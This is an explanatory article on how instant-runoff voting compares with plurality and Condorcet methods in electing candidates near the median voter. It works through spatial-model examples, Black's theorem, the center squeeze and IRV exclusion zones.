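# Does instant-runoff voting elect more extreme winners than Condorcet methods? The moderation argument in spatial election models

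## What do the two voting rules do, and how is a moderate winner measured?

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects one person from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. The count eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, transfers each of those ballots to the voter's next choice, and repeats until someone has a majority of the ballots still in the count. Australia and Ireland have used IRV since the early twentieth century. In the United States, where it is usually called ranked-choice voting, Maine, Alaska and cities including San Francisco and Minneapolis use it for some elections. Condorcet methods, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, use the same kind of ballot but compare the candidates in pairs and elect the one who beats every rival head-to-head. Political elections have rarely used them, so most of the evidence on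 how they would perform comes from models and from recounts of ballots cast under IRV.

Much of the American case for IRV concerns polarisation. The campaign group FairVote argued in *Ranked choice voting lowers polarization in politics* (2024) that a candidate who needs a majority must often win second and third choices from opponents' supporters, which rewards civility and discourages hyperpartisanship. Alaskans heard a similar case before they rejected a repeal of the system in November 2026, for the second time in two years, by 53.52% to 46.48% in the unofficial count. Supporters there say it rewards politicians who reach beyond their party's base, as Percival reported in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (2026), while opponents complain that it confuses voters and lets little-known candidates advance on minimal support.

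Other scholars support ranked ballots but object to how IRV counts them. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, used a survey of more than 50,000 Americans to simulate elections in every state. They found that IRV elects winners farther from the state's median voter (the voter with half the electorate on each side) than other ranked rules do, and that the difference is largest in the most polarised states. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, urge states to experiment with Condorcet methods for a similar reason. Foley co-wrote both works, so they are not independent assessments.

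The reformers and these critics can both be right, because the reformers are usually comparing IRV with plurality, the rule under which most Americans vote, while the critics are comparing it with Condorcet methods. In *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) proved that in a standard model IRV protects moderate candidates in a way that plurality does not, and they note that Condorcet methods protect them too. FairVote's argument is also about how candidates campaign, whereas the models mostly keep candidates' positions fixed and examine who wins under the counting rule.

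### One set of ballots, three winners

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first-place votes, without counting lower rankings. IRV uses a ballot's lower rankings only after eliminating the candidates ranked above them. A Condorcet method uses all the rankings at once. It compares the candidates in pairs, and the candidate ranked above the other on more ballots wins the comparison. A ranked candidate counts as above an unranked one, and a ballot that ranks neither is not counted in that comparison. A candidate who wins every comparison against the others is the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet method is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

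The three rules can pick three different people. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, give an example with 480 voters and three candidates. Each column shows how many voters cast a particular ballot:

| Voters | 20 | 130 | 30 | 40 | 120 | 10 | 50 | 70 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | A | B | B | B | C | C | C |
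| Second | B | C | – | A | C | – | A | B | – |
| Third | C | B | – | C | A | – | B | A | – |

A table like this is called a preference profile. Fifty of the voters cast bullet votes, which rank only one candidate. A bullet vote is the shortest kind of truncated ballot, which is any ballot that does not rank all the candidates.

A has 180 first places, B has 170 and C has 130, so A wins under plurality.

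IRV eliminates C. Of C's 130 ballots, 50 go to A, 70 go to B, and 10 drop out of the count because they rank nobody else. B then beats A by 240 to 230. B's 240 votes are a majority of the 470 ballots still in the count, but only half of the original 480.

C is the Condorcet winner. C beats A by 250 to 220, with 130 ballots that rank C first and 120 from B's supporters who rank C second, against 180 plus 40 for A. C also beats B by 260 to 190. (McCune and colleagues print 230 for B, but their ballots add up to 190, and C wins on either figure.) C has the fewest first-place votes, so IRV eliminates C before C can face either rival head to head. Voting theorists call this early elimination a center squeeze when the eliminated candidate is a centrist who has lost first-place votes to rivals on both sides.

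Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In an example from Foley and Maskin, 35% of voters rank three candidates x, y, z, another 34% rank them y, z, x, and the remaining 31% rank them z, x, y. Then x beats y by 66 to 34, y beats z by 69 to 31, and z beats x by 65 to 35. Each candidate loses to another, so a Condorcet method needs a further rule to choose a winner. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest. The vote against x in its worst defeat is 65%, compared with 66% for y and 69% for z, so x wins. Black's method, which falls back on points for each place in the ranking, elects y from the same ballots.

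The choice of tie-breaker matters little for the question of moderation. McCune and colleagues use minimax, but more than 99% of their simulated elections have a Condorcet winner, so a different tie-breaker would barely change their results.

The simulations of IRV and Condorcet methods also assume that voters are sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Voting Methods* distinguishes sincere voters, whose ballots reflect their opinions of the candidates, from strategic voters, who mark the ballot they expect to produce the result they want.

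### Voters and candidates on a line

We can't tell from the profile alone whether C is a moderate, because that depends on the candidates' positions, which a spatial model supplies. The simplest spatial model has one dimension, a line from left to right. Each voter has an ideal point on the line, each candidate has a position on it, and each voter ranks the candidates by distance from that ideal point, nearest first.

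In *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, Miller (2014) distinguishes between ranking by distance and a weaker assumption, single-peaked preferences, which dates to Duncan Black's work in the 1940s. Voters with single-peaked preferences prefer the closer of two candidates on the same side of their ideal point, but they may rank candidates on opposite sides either way, whatever the distances. An example by Tomlinson and colleagues has four candidates on a line from 0 to 1: A at 0.2, B at 0.3, C at 0.4 and D at 0.85. A voter at 0.5 who ranks by distance must rank them C, B, A, D. If the voter's preferences are only single-peaked, C must still come above B and B above A, but D, the only candidate on the other side, could go anywhere, even first.

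With three candidates on a line, preferences are single-peaked exactly when no voter ranks the middle candidate last. The 480-voter profile fails this test whichever candidate is placed in the middle. Of its 430 complete rankings, 190 put A last, 180 put B last and 60 put C last. C is the most plausible centrist, but voters on a line who ranked by distance could not have cast all of these ballots.

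In a small electorate with an odd number of voters, the median voter is the one in the middle when the voters are lined up by position. For large electorates, we can more conveniently treat the voters as a continuous distribution and write $F(x)$ for the share of them to the left of $x$. This function, called the cumulative distribution, rises from 0 at the left end of the line to 1 at the right end, and the median voter is at the point $m$ where $F(m) = 1/2$.

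With $F$ in hand, first-place votes are a matter of subtraction. The supporters of two neighbouring candidates divide at the midpoint between them. If the candidates stand at $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_k$, then candidate $i$ has the vote share

$$v(x_i) = F\left(\frac{x_i + x_{i+1}}{2}\right) - F\left(\frac{x_{i-1} + x_i}{2}\right),$$

where the first term is 1 for the rightmost candidate and the second term is 0 for the leftmost. After each elimination the same formula applies to the candidates who remain.

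Suppose the voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that $F(x) = x$. The midpoints between the four candidates are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.625, and the IRV count goes as follows:

| Round | A (0.2) | B (0.3) | C (0.4) | D (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 30% | out | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | out | out | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Plurality would elect D, because D has the right-hand side of the line to himself while three rivals share the left. IRV elects C. A Condorcet method also elects C, because C beats A by 70 to 30, B by 65 to 35 and D by 62.5 to 37.5. C is the candidate nearest the median voter, who stands at 0.5. In this model, the Condorcet winner is always the candidate nearest the median voter, by a theorem of Black's.

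IRV offers no such guarantee. Tomlinson and colleagues put the same four candidates before a polarised electorate, with voters clustered toward the two ends of the line. D still has the most first-place votes, but IRV now elects A, at 0.2. If the two clusters are the same size, the median voter is still at 0.5 and C is still the Condorcet winner, so here too the three rules elect three different candidates.

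### The moderation gap

In that polarised electorate, the IRV winner is 0.3 from the median voter and the Condorcet winner is 0.1 away. This literature mostly uses "extreme" to mean far from the median voter, so the IRV winner is more extreme by 0.2. A single election proves little, because its four candidates can be placed to produce a desired result. Researchers therefore generate thousands of elections, often by drawing the candidates at random from the voters, and compare averages. The moderation gap is the IRV winner's average distance from the median voter minus that of the Condorcet method's winner.

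One can state it as a difference or as a percentage of the Condorcet figure. In one set of simulations by McCune and colleagues, with four candidates, two-peaked electorates and voters who rank everyone and know exactly where everyone stands, the average distance across the states is 0.142 under IRV and 0.101 under a Condorcet method. The line has length 1. The gap is

$$0.142 - 0.101 = 0.041, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.041}{0.101} = 40.6\%.$$

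An IRV winner who is "41% more extreme" than the Condorcet winner is, on average, farther from the median by about 4% of the length of the political spectrum. The relative figure does not depend on the units of the line, but it exaggerates small differences when the Condorcet winners are very close to the median. A move from 0.02 to 0.03 is a 50% increase, while a move from 0.20 to 0.25 is only a 25% increase, even though it is five times as long. It is best to have both numbers.

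The measure has some features that are easy to miss. It starts from the median voter, wherever that voter happens to be, and not from the midpoint of the line. In a conservative state with its median voter at 0.7, a winner at 0.7 counts as perfectly moderate and a winner at 0.5 does not. Tomlinson and colleagues instead call a candidate more extreme the closer the candidate is to either end of the line. The two usages agree when the electorate is symmetric, which is the case they mostly study, and can part company when it is lopsided. Distance also ignores direction, so a winner 0.1 to the left of the median and a winner 0.1 to the right get the same score. (Whether voters should want a winner near the median at all is a separate matter.)

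An average gap can also arise in very different ways. In any one election, let the extra distance be the IRV winner's distance from the median voter minus the Condorcet method's. When the two rules elect the same person, the extra distance is zero. Only the elections in which they disagree contribute anything to the average, and so

$$\text{average gap} = \text{share of elections in which the rules disagree} \times \text{average extra distance in those elections}.$$

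For example, suppose that the rules agree in 800 of 1,000 simulated elections, and that in the other 200 the IRV winner is on average 0.15 farther from the median voter than the Condorcet winner. The identity gives an average gap of 20% × 0.15 = 0.03 across all 1,000 elections. If the Condorcet winners are on average 0.10 from the median, the IRV winners are on average 0.13 away, or 30% farther.

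Now suppose that the rules disagree in only 100 of the 1,000 elections, but that the IRV winner is 0.30 farther out when they do. The average gap is again 0.03, or 30%. But with IRV, a state in the first example would get a somewhat less moderate winner in one election out of five, while a state in the second would get a far less moderate winner in one out of ten. Anyone who wants to know what switching rules would mean for a particular election therefore needs to know both how often the rules disagree and how much less moderate the IRV winner is when they do.

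In the simplest model, where every voter ranks every candidate by true distance, the gap cannot be negative because the Condorcet winner is always the candidate nearest the median voter. Simulation is needed only to find the gap's size. When some voters leave candidates off their ballots or misjudge where the candidates stand, the candidate who wins every head-to-head count may not be the nearest one, and IRV may sometimes elect someone closer to the median. The gap can then be zero even if the rules often elect different winners. For example, if the rules disagree in 30% of elections, and the IRV winner is 0.10 farther from the median in half of those and 0.10 closer in the other half, the differences cancel.

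## Why can instant-runoff voting miss the candidate nearest the median voter?

In the simplest model, the moderation gap cannot be negative. This follows from a theorem that Duncan Black published in 1948, which can be proved in a few lines.

### Black's theorem

Black was thinking of committees. Vlek's *Duncan Black* describes a committee that votes on every pair of motions and adopts the one that beats all the others. The same argument applies to candidates.

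Let the median voter be at $m$, the candidate nearest to $m$ at $a$, and any rival at $b$. Suppose $b$ is to the right of $a$ (the other case is the mirror image). Voters to the left of the midpoint of $a$ and $b$ prefer $a$, so it is enough to show that this midpoint is to the right of $m$.

The rival must be to the right of the median voter. Otherwise $a$, which is further left still, would be the more distant of the two. And because $b$ is farther from $m$ than $a$ is,

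$$b - m > |a - m| \ge m - a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{a+b}{2} > m.$$

Every voter at or to the left of $m$ therefore prefers $a$, and these voters make up half the electorate. Any voters between $m$ and the midpoint also prefer $a$, which makes a majority. Since $b$ could be any rival, the candidate nearest $m$ beats every other candidate head-to-head.

The proof holds for any number of candidates and any shape of electorate, whether bunched in the middle, split into two camps or lopsided. It requires only that $a$ is nearer the median voter than $b$, not that $a$ is the nearest of all the candidates. So the nearer candidate wins every head-to-head contest, and these contests rank all the candidates by distance from the median voter, without cycles. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) calls such an order the Condorcet ranking. In the earlier example with candidates at 0.2,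 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85, the plurality winner, at 0.85, would lose to each of the other three and so comes last in the Condorcet ranking.

Foley and Maskin prove a version of the theorem that needs only single-peaked preferences. If a rival stands to the right of the median voter's favourite candidate, every voter whose own favourite is that candidate or someone further left prefers that candidate to the rival. These voters are a majority. This version guarantees a Condorcet winner but supports a weaker conclusion about moderation, because the median voter's favourite need not be the nearest candidate unless voters rank by distance. Both versions need a single dimension. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out that the theorem does not extend to candidates who differ in more than one.

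Atkinson, Foley and Ganz simulated 100,000 elections for each state. As McCune and colleagues explain, these elections meet the theorem's conditions because every voter ranks all four candidates by true distance. The finding that Condorcet winners were more moderate on average therefore follows from the theorem and isn't a discovery about American voters. The simulations are informative about how much more moderate those winners were, and in which states.

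### The center squeeze

The last round of an IRV count is a majority contest between two candidates, so by Black's theorem the finalist nearer the median voter wins. The candidate nearest the median therefore wins whenever she reaches the final round. IRV can miss her only by eliminating her in an earlier round, based solely on first-place votes. Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, use this result to reduce their analysis of three-candidate elections to the first round.

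Let the three candidates be L, M and R, in order from left to right, with M the nearest to the median voter. With the same letters for their positions, the earlier vote-share formula gives

$$v(L) = F\left(\frac{L+M}{2}\right), \quad v(M) = F\left(\frac{M+R}{2}\right) - F\left(\frac{L+M}{2}\right), \quad v(R) = 1 - F\left(\frac{M+R}{2}\right).$$

If $v(M)$ is the smallest, IRV eliminates M, and whichever of L and R is nearer the median voter wins.

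The candidate nearest the median voter can be squeezed out only if she has a rival on each side, as Grofman and Feld (2004) show in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*. If she were the leftmost candidate, every voter who preferred her to her only neighbour would rank her first, because no candidate would be to her left. By Black's theorem those voters are a majority, so she would win in the first round.

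A candidate with neighbours on both sides has no such protection. M's first-place votes come from voters between the two midpoints, an interval of length $(R-L)/2$ wherever M stands between her rivals. If voters are evenly spread, M cannot gain first-place votes by moving between L and R, and her share grows only if L and R move farther apart.

Suppose the voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1, with L at 0.3, M at 0.5 and R at 0.75. Now compare the count with one in which R stands at 0.95 instead:

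| | L (0.3) | M (0.5) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R at 0.75, first round | 40% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| R at 0.75, final | 52.5% | out | 47.5% |
| R at 0.95, first round | 40% | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| R at 0.95, final | 40% | 60% | out |

With R at 0.75, IRV eliminates M and elects L, even though M would beat L by 60 to 40 and R by 62.5 to 37.5. M is at 0.5, and with evenly spread voters, at least half the electorate prefers 0.5 to any given alternative, so *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025) calls the position itself a Condorcet winner. All of L's and R's supporters, 77.5% of the voters, rank M second, but IRV never counts those second choices.

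With R at 0.95, M picks up the voters between 0.625 and 0.725 and overtakes R. IRV eliminates R, all of R's supporters transfer to M, and M wins. The outcome changes when R passes 0.9, where M and R have 30% each.

R loses both elections, but moving to the extreme changes the winner from L to M, whom all of R's supporters prefer. M would also win if R did not run. R at 0.75 is therefore a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes who wins.

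Foley and Maskin object to IRV on the same grounds, using an example with candidates called Red, Purple and Blue. Red has 45% of the first-place votes, Blue has 30%, and Purple, the centrist, has 25%. Purple would beat Red by 55 to 45 and Blue by 70 to 30 head to head, but IRV eliminates Purple first, and Red wins because Purple's supporters prefer Red to Blue. If Blue's supporters instead ranked Blue last, Purple would win outright with 55% of the first-place votes, even though no voter had changed their preference between Purple and Red.

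IRV stops weak candidates from being spoilers, though advocates often present it as a cure for spoilers generally. When R is at 0.95, for example, R is eliminated first and does not hurt M. But a losing candidate who is strong enough to outlast the centrist can still be a spoiler. Something similar happened in Burlington's 2009 mayoral election and Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House.

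A center squeeze can also elect a candidate who does poorly by other standards. Suppose that L has 34% of the first-place votes, M has 21% and R has 45%. M is eliminated, and M's votes split 17 to 4 in favour of L, who wins the final round 51 to 49. But if each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, L comes last, with 85 points per hundred voters to 94 for R and 121 for M. In the spatial models of *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026), the elections in which IRV chooses the weakest candidate by a measure of this kind tend to be center squeezes.

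The squeeze happens because IRV uses first-place votes to decide whom to eliminate, not simply because it eliminates candidates one at a time. Grofman and Feld compare IRV with the Coombs rule, which also works in rounds but eliminates the candidate with the most last-place votes. With sincere, single-peaked preferences, the Coombs rule always elects the median voter's favourite. If that candidate has rivals on both sides, nobody ranks her last. If all her rivals are on one side, a majority ranks her first and the candidate at the far end last. In the example with R at 0.75, 52.5% of voters rank R last and 47.5% rank L last, so the Coombs rule eliminates R, and M then beats L.

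The Coombs rule also has weaknesses. Grofman and Feld concede that voters would find it natural to rank their favourite's strongest rival last, whatever they thought of that rival. Tomlinson and colleagues note that the rule is very sensitive to incomplete ballots.

The Coombs rule's advantage over IRV also depends on voters preferring a compromise to the opposite extreme. Grofman and Feld give the example of American hawks late in the Vietnam War who wanted all-out war but preferred withdrawal to muddling through. If every voter thought that way about the middle option, IRV would always elect the Condorcet winner and the Coombs rule might not. Grofman and Feld consider such preferences much rarer than single-peaked ones, which seems right for left–right politics.

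### Between plurality and a Condorcet method

Grofman and Feld proved that when voters have single-peaked preferences and vote sincerely among at most four candidates, IRV elects the median voter's favourite whenever plurality does. Under these conditions, IRV is therefore at least as likely as plurality to elect that candidate.

With three candidates, the plurality winner has the most first-place votes, so she cannot be eliminated first and always reaches the final round. If she is also the median voter's favourite, she wins that round.

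For four candidates, call them A, B, C and D from left to right. If the median voter's favourite is at either end, she has a majority and wins at once. Otherwise she is B or C. Suppose she is B, and that B has the most first-place votes. B stands between A and everyone else, so any supporter of C or D prefers B to A, and A cannot receive a transfer while B is still in the count. A started behind B and therefore stays behind B. When three candidates remain, either A is one of them, and B is not last, or A has already gone, and B is now the leftmost candidate and has a majority. B wins in both cases. (Grofman and Feld go through the eliminations one by one and overlook the possibility that C goes out first, but the result holds there too.)

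The argument needs a side of the field on which the median voter's favourite has only one rival. With five candidates there can be two on each side, and then both inner rivals can grow by absorbing the outer ones. Grofman and Feld give an example with evenly spread voters, which looks like this on a line from 0 to 1:

| | A (0.09) | B (0.29) | C (0.5) | D (0.71) | E (0.91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
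| First round | 19% | 20.5% | 21% | 20.5% | 19% |
| After A and E go out | out | 39.5% | 21% | 39.5% | out |

C wins under plurality and is the Condorcet winner, but IRV eliminates C in third place. B and D then tie, and whichever wins the tie-break is 0.21 from the median voter.

C's plurality lead in that example is only half a percentage point, but the reversal doesn't depend on a close race. Tomlinson and colleagues place five candidates at approximately 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The centrist leads the first round with 30%, and the next two candidates have about 25% each. After the two outermost candidates are eliminated, the centrist still has 30% but the other two have 35% each, so the centrist is eliminated next.

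Such cases seem to be exceptions. Grofman and Feld cite simulations by Anthony McGann in which IRV elected the Condorcet winner more often than plurality did under almost any distribution of voters along a line. They also cite a study of ballots from five American Psychological Association elections. Filling in the incomplete rankings in two ways gave ten sets of results, all with a Condorcet winner. IRV failed to elect that candidate in two sets and plurality failed in five, although five elections in one professional society are a small sample.

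Tomlinson and colleagues covered a case that Grofman and Feld's theorem leaves out, elections in which plurality misses the median voter's favourite. They proved that if voters rank candidates by distance and there are at most four candidates, the IRV winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner. With three candidates, neither the plurality winner nor the IRV winner can be eliminated first, so if they differ, they meet in the final round, where the one nearer the median voter wins. They state the result for symmetric electorates, but their proof also works for asymmetric ones if we measure extremeness as distance from the median voter.

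Together with Black's theorem, this implies that, in elections with two to four candidates, the Condorcet winner is at least as close to the median voter as the IRV winner, who is at least as close as the plurality winner. This order reflects how many head-to-head comparisons each rule uses. A Condorcet method compares every pair of candidates. IRV compares one pair, in its final round, so its winner always beats at least one opponent and is never the candidate farthest from the median. Plurality compares none, so it can elect a candidate who would lose to every rival head-to-head.

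If M moves from 0.5 to 0.45 in the earlier example, while L stays at 0.3 and R at 0.75, the three rules elect three different candidates. The first-place shares are now 37.5% for L, 22.5% for M and 40% for R. Plurality elects R, who is 0.25 from the median voter. IRV eliminates M and elects L, who is 0.2 away. A Condorcet method elects M, who is 0.05 away. In this election, IRV's winner is 0.05 closer to the median voter than plurality's, which is only a quarter of the improvement a Condorcet method achieves.

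To see how often this happens, we can use the set-up of Atkinson and Ganz, who fix M at the median and draw L at random from the left half of the electorate and R from the right half. If the voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1, M can never get first-place votes from anyone to the left of 0.25 or to the right of 0.75, because the midpoints cannot lie that far out. IRV eliminates M if

$$d_L + d_R + \max(d_L, d_R) < 1,$$

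where $d_L$ and $d_R$ are the distances of L and R from the median. Averaging over all possible positions of L and R gives these results:

| Rule | How often M wins | Winner's average distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 in 6 | 0.106 |
| IRV | 1 in 3 | 0.074 |
| Condorcet method | always | 0 |

So IRV doubles the centrist's chances but still eliminates her in two elections out of three, and the winner is then on average 0.11 from the median voter. These figures make IRV look worse than it would in most elections, because the set-up always puts one candidate exactly at the median with a rival on each side. If all three candidates were drawn at random from the whole electorate, the one nearest the median would sometimes be the leftmost or rightmost of the three, so she could not be squeezed between two rivals.

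## How far from the centre can an instant-runoff winner be?

A centre squeeze happens only if the rivals are close enough to the centrist to take her first-place votes. If they are too far from her, she keeps more than a third of the vote and stays in the count. Tomlinson and colleagues used this to set a limit on how extreme an IRV winner can be. When voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1, nobody outside the interval from 1/6 to 5/6 can win if anybody inside it is running.

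They call such an interval an exclusion zone, meaning a set of positions that must contain the winner if it contains any candidate. The result holds for any number of candidates at any positions, so it doesn't depend on how a simulation draws its candidates. It does depend on where the voters are, and it assumes that they rank every candidate by distance along a single line. McCune and colleagues have since used simulations to study how truncated ballots affect IRV's winners, and *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* extends the theory to several dimensions and to networks of voters.

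### The middle two-thirds

IRV eliminates candidates one at a time, so an outsider can win only if IRV eliminates the last remaining candidate inside the interval. Let $x$ be that candidate's position. We need to show that IRV cannot eliminate this candidate while any outsiders remain.

Suppose first that there are outsiders on both sides, the nearest of them at $a < 1/6$ and $b > 5/6$. With evenly spread voters, the vote share of a candidate with two neighbours is half the distance between those neighbours, so

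$$v(x) = \frac{b-a}{2} > \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{5}{6} - \frac{1}{6}\right) = \frac{1}{3}.$$

At least three candidates remain, and they cannot all have more than a third of the vote. So another candidate has less than $x$, and IRV eliminates an outsider.

Now suppose all the remaining outsiders are on one side, say the right. The nearest is at $b > 5/6$, and $x$ is at least 1/6, so the midpoint between them is to the right of 1/2. Everyone to the left of that midpoint ranks $x$ first, which gives $x$ a majority. So the last insider either wins outright or survives each elimination until winning.

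No smaller symmetric interval has this property. For example, with candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.81, the first-round shares are 35%, 30.5% and 34.5%. IRV eliminates the candidate at the centre, and the candidate at 0.2 wins the final round by 50.5% to 49.5%. The interval from 0.21 to 0.79 is therefore not an exclusion zone, because it contains the centre candidate but not the winner.

The same construction rules out any interval $[d, 1-d]$ with $d > 1/6$. Choose a $c$ between 1/6 and $d$, and put candidates at $c$, 1/2 and $1-c$. The middle candidate gets $1/2 - c$, which is less than a third, and each of the others gets $1/4 + c/2$, which is more than a third. IRV eliminates the middle candidate, and both of the remaining candidates are outside the interval. (They tie in the last round, but it doesn't matter who wins the tie-break.)

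Every wider interval, from $c$ to $1-c$ with $c < 1/6$, is also an exclusion zone, because the outsiders are even farther apart and the last insider's share is even larger. So an IRV winner outside the middle two-thirds must be the candidate nearest the centre. If the winner were at 0.1 and a rival at 0.12, for example, the interval from 0.11 to 0.89 would be an exclusion zone that contains the rival but not the winner, which is impossible.

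With evenly spread voters, IRV and a Condorcet method can disagree only when the IRV winner is within 1/3 of the median voter. The IRV winner's distance from the median therefore always exceeds the Condorcet winner's by less than 1/3. The difference can be as close to 1/3 as we like. For example, with candidates at 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83, IRV eliminates the one at 0.5 first and elects a candidate 0.33 from the median.

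IRV can elect a candidate at 0.17, about a third of the political spectrum from the centre, even when a candidate at the exact median is running. Such a winner has 83% of the voters on one side. Tomlinson and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that IRV cannot elect extreme candidates over moderates, but "moderate" here covers the middle two-thirds of the line. The theorem rules out winners from the fringes but does not limit who wins within the moderate zone, which is what critics of IRV are mostly concerned with.

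### Zones for the other rules

For any two exclusion zones of the same rule, one contains the other. Otherwise there would be a position $s$ in the first zone but not the second, and a position $t$ in the second but not the first. In an election between only two candidates, at $s$ and $t$, the first zone would require $s$ to win and the second would require $t$ to win. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* uses this argument to show that every rule has a single smallest zone, which may be the whole line.

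When the electorate is symmetric around 1/2, a zone is either a symmetric interval around the centre or the centre itself. With two candidates, plurality, IRV and Condorcet methods all elect the majority winner, who is the candidate nearer the centre, so a zone that contains a position must also contain every position nearer the centre. We can therefore compare the rules by the size of their smallest zones.

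For a Condorcet method, every symmetric interval around the centre is an exclusion zone. If the interval contains any candidate, it contains the one nearest the centre, and that candidate wins. The smallest zone is the single point 1/2. Tomlinson and colleagues note that the Coombs rule, which eliminates the candidate with the most last-place votes, has the same zones. For Condorcet methods, the median voter's position is the smallest zone however voters are distributed.

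Plurality has no exclusion zone apart from a technicality at the two ends of the line. However extreme a candidate is, adding enough rivals elsewhere can split the rest of the vote into smaller shares. For example, suppose one candidate is at 0.05 and eleven more are spaced 0.08 apart from 0.15 to 0.95. The candidate at 0.05 wins with 10% of the vote, because the candidates at 0.15 and 0.95 get 9% each and the other nine get 8% each. With the same ballots, a Condorcet method elects the candidate at 0.47, and IRV must elect someone between 1/6 and 5/6.

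The technicality is that a candidate standing at exactly 0 cannot win. This candidate and the nearest rival split the voters between them equally, but the rival also has supporters on the other side and so always gets more votes. The smallest zone for plurality is therefore the whole line without its endpoints, provided no two candidates share a position.

The difference between plurality and IRV grows with the number of candidates. If voters are evenly spread and $k$ candidates take positions at random along the line, the chance that no candidate is between 1/6 and 5/6 is $(1/3)^k$. IRV therefore elects someone from outside the middle two-thirds in 1 election in 27 with three candidates, and 1 in 243 with five.

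Tomlinson and colleagues proved that under plurality, the winner's position becomes evenly distributed over the whole line as the number of candidates grows. They first imagine the voters and candidates on a circle, where no position has an advantage, so the winner is equally likely to be anywhere. The winner is the candidate with the most space between their two neighbours. Cutting the circle to make a line changes the vote shares of only the two candidates next to the cut, and in a large field neither is likely to win. By their formula, the winner among 100 candidates gets only about 3% of the vote, a share that is as easy to get near the ends of the line as in the middle.

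### Other electorates

The bounds of 1/6 and 5/6 come from the assumption that voters are evenly spread. The earlier four-candidate example, with A at 0.2, B at 0.3, C at 0.4 and D at 0.85, shows that the distribution of voters can change the winner. C's first-place votes come from voters between 0.35 and 0.625. In the published version of the paper, Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that this range contains 40% of voters if they are bunched around the centre, 28% if they are evenly spread and 18% if they are polarised. IRV elects C in the first two electorates and A in the third.

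For any electorate that is symmetric around 1/2, they give a condition under which $[c, 1-c]$ is an exclusion zone. Place the last insider at $x$ and a rival at each end of the zone, and let $p = (x+c)/2$ and $q = (1+x-c)/2$ be the midpoints between the insider and the two rivals. The condition is

$$F(q) - F(p) > \frac{1}{3} \quad \text{whenever } c \le x \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

$F(x)$ is the share of voters to the left of $x$. The left-hand side is the smallest vote share that the last insider could have, with rivals just outside the zone at both ends. If this share is always more than a third, IRV cannot eliminate the last insider, and the rest of the proof applies unchanged. By symmetry, the same argument covers insiders to the right of 1/2.

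Put more simply, an interval is an exclusion zone if every stretch half its length inside it contains more than a third of the voters. This is because the insider's supporters occupy a stretch of length $1/2 - c$, half the length of the zone, which moves from $[c, 1/2]$ to $[1/2, 1-c]$ as $x$ moves from one end of the zone to the other. With evenly spread voters, the stretch must be at least 1/3 long, so the zone must be at least 2/3 long.

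This version also works for lopsided electorates, which Tomlinson and colleagues expect to have exclusion zones but leave for future work. Let the median voter be at $m$, and suppose every stretch of length $r$ between $m - r$ and $m + r$ contains more than a third of the voters. An insider then has more than a third of the vote if there are rivals on both sides, and a majority, by Black's theorem, if all the rivals are on one side. So no candidate farther than $r$ from the median voter can win if a candidate within $r$ is running.

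To find the zone for a particular electorate, we look for the stretch with the fewest voters. If voters become more numerous toward the centre, it is the one at the edge of the zone, $[c, 1/2]$. It contains $1/2 - F(c)$ of the voters, which is at least a third when $F(c) \le 1/6$. The middle two-thirds of the voters, rather than of the line, then form an exclusion zone. If voters become scarcer toward the centre, the stretch with the fewest voters is the one around 1/2, and the condition becomes

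$$F\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{c}{2}\right) \le \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c \le 2\left(F^{-1}(1/3) - \frac{1}{4}\right),$$

where $F^{-1}(1/3)$ is the position with a third of the voters to its left.

The table shows the results of these formulas for four electorates in which voter density changes at a steady rate from the centre to each end of the line.

| Electorate | Density at the ends | Density at the centre | Voters left of 1/4 | Exclusion zone |
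|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0 | 2 | 12.5% | 0.289 to 0.711 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.167 to 0.833 |
| Shallow V | 1.5 | 0.5 | 31.25% | 0.043 to 0.957 |
| Deep V | 2 | 0 | 37.5% | none |

(For the tent, the smallest zone may be slightly narrower than this. It cannot be narrower than 0.316 to 0.684, because rivals standing just outside a narrower zone could squeeze out a candidate at 1/2. For the even electorate and the shallow V, the zones shown are the smallest possible.)

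The zone grows quickly as more voters sit towards the ends of the line. In the shallow V, voters are three times as dense at the ends as at the centre, and the zone already covers 91% of the line. If candidates stand at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.91, evenly spread voters give them 30%, 40.5% and 29.5% of the vote, and the centrist wins. In the shallow V, the shares are 36%, 28.5% and 35.5%, so IRV eliminates the centrist and elects the candidate at 0.1.

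### The reversal

The deep V has no exclusion zone. A centrist at 1/2 should do best when her two rivals stand at the extreme ends of the line, 0 and 1, because she then gets every vote between 1/4 and 3/4. In the deep V, only 25% of the electorate is in that middle half, and each rival gets 37.5%. IRV therefore eliminates the centrist and elects one of the two most extreme candidates possible. A Condorcet method would elect the centrist, so the IRV winner is 1/2 farther from the centre, the largest difference possible in a symmetric electorate.

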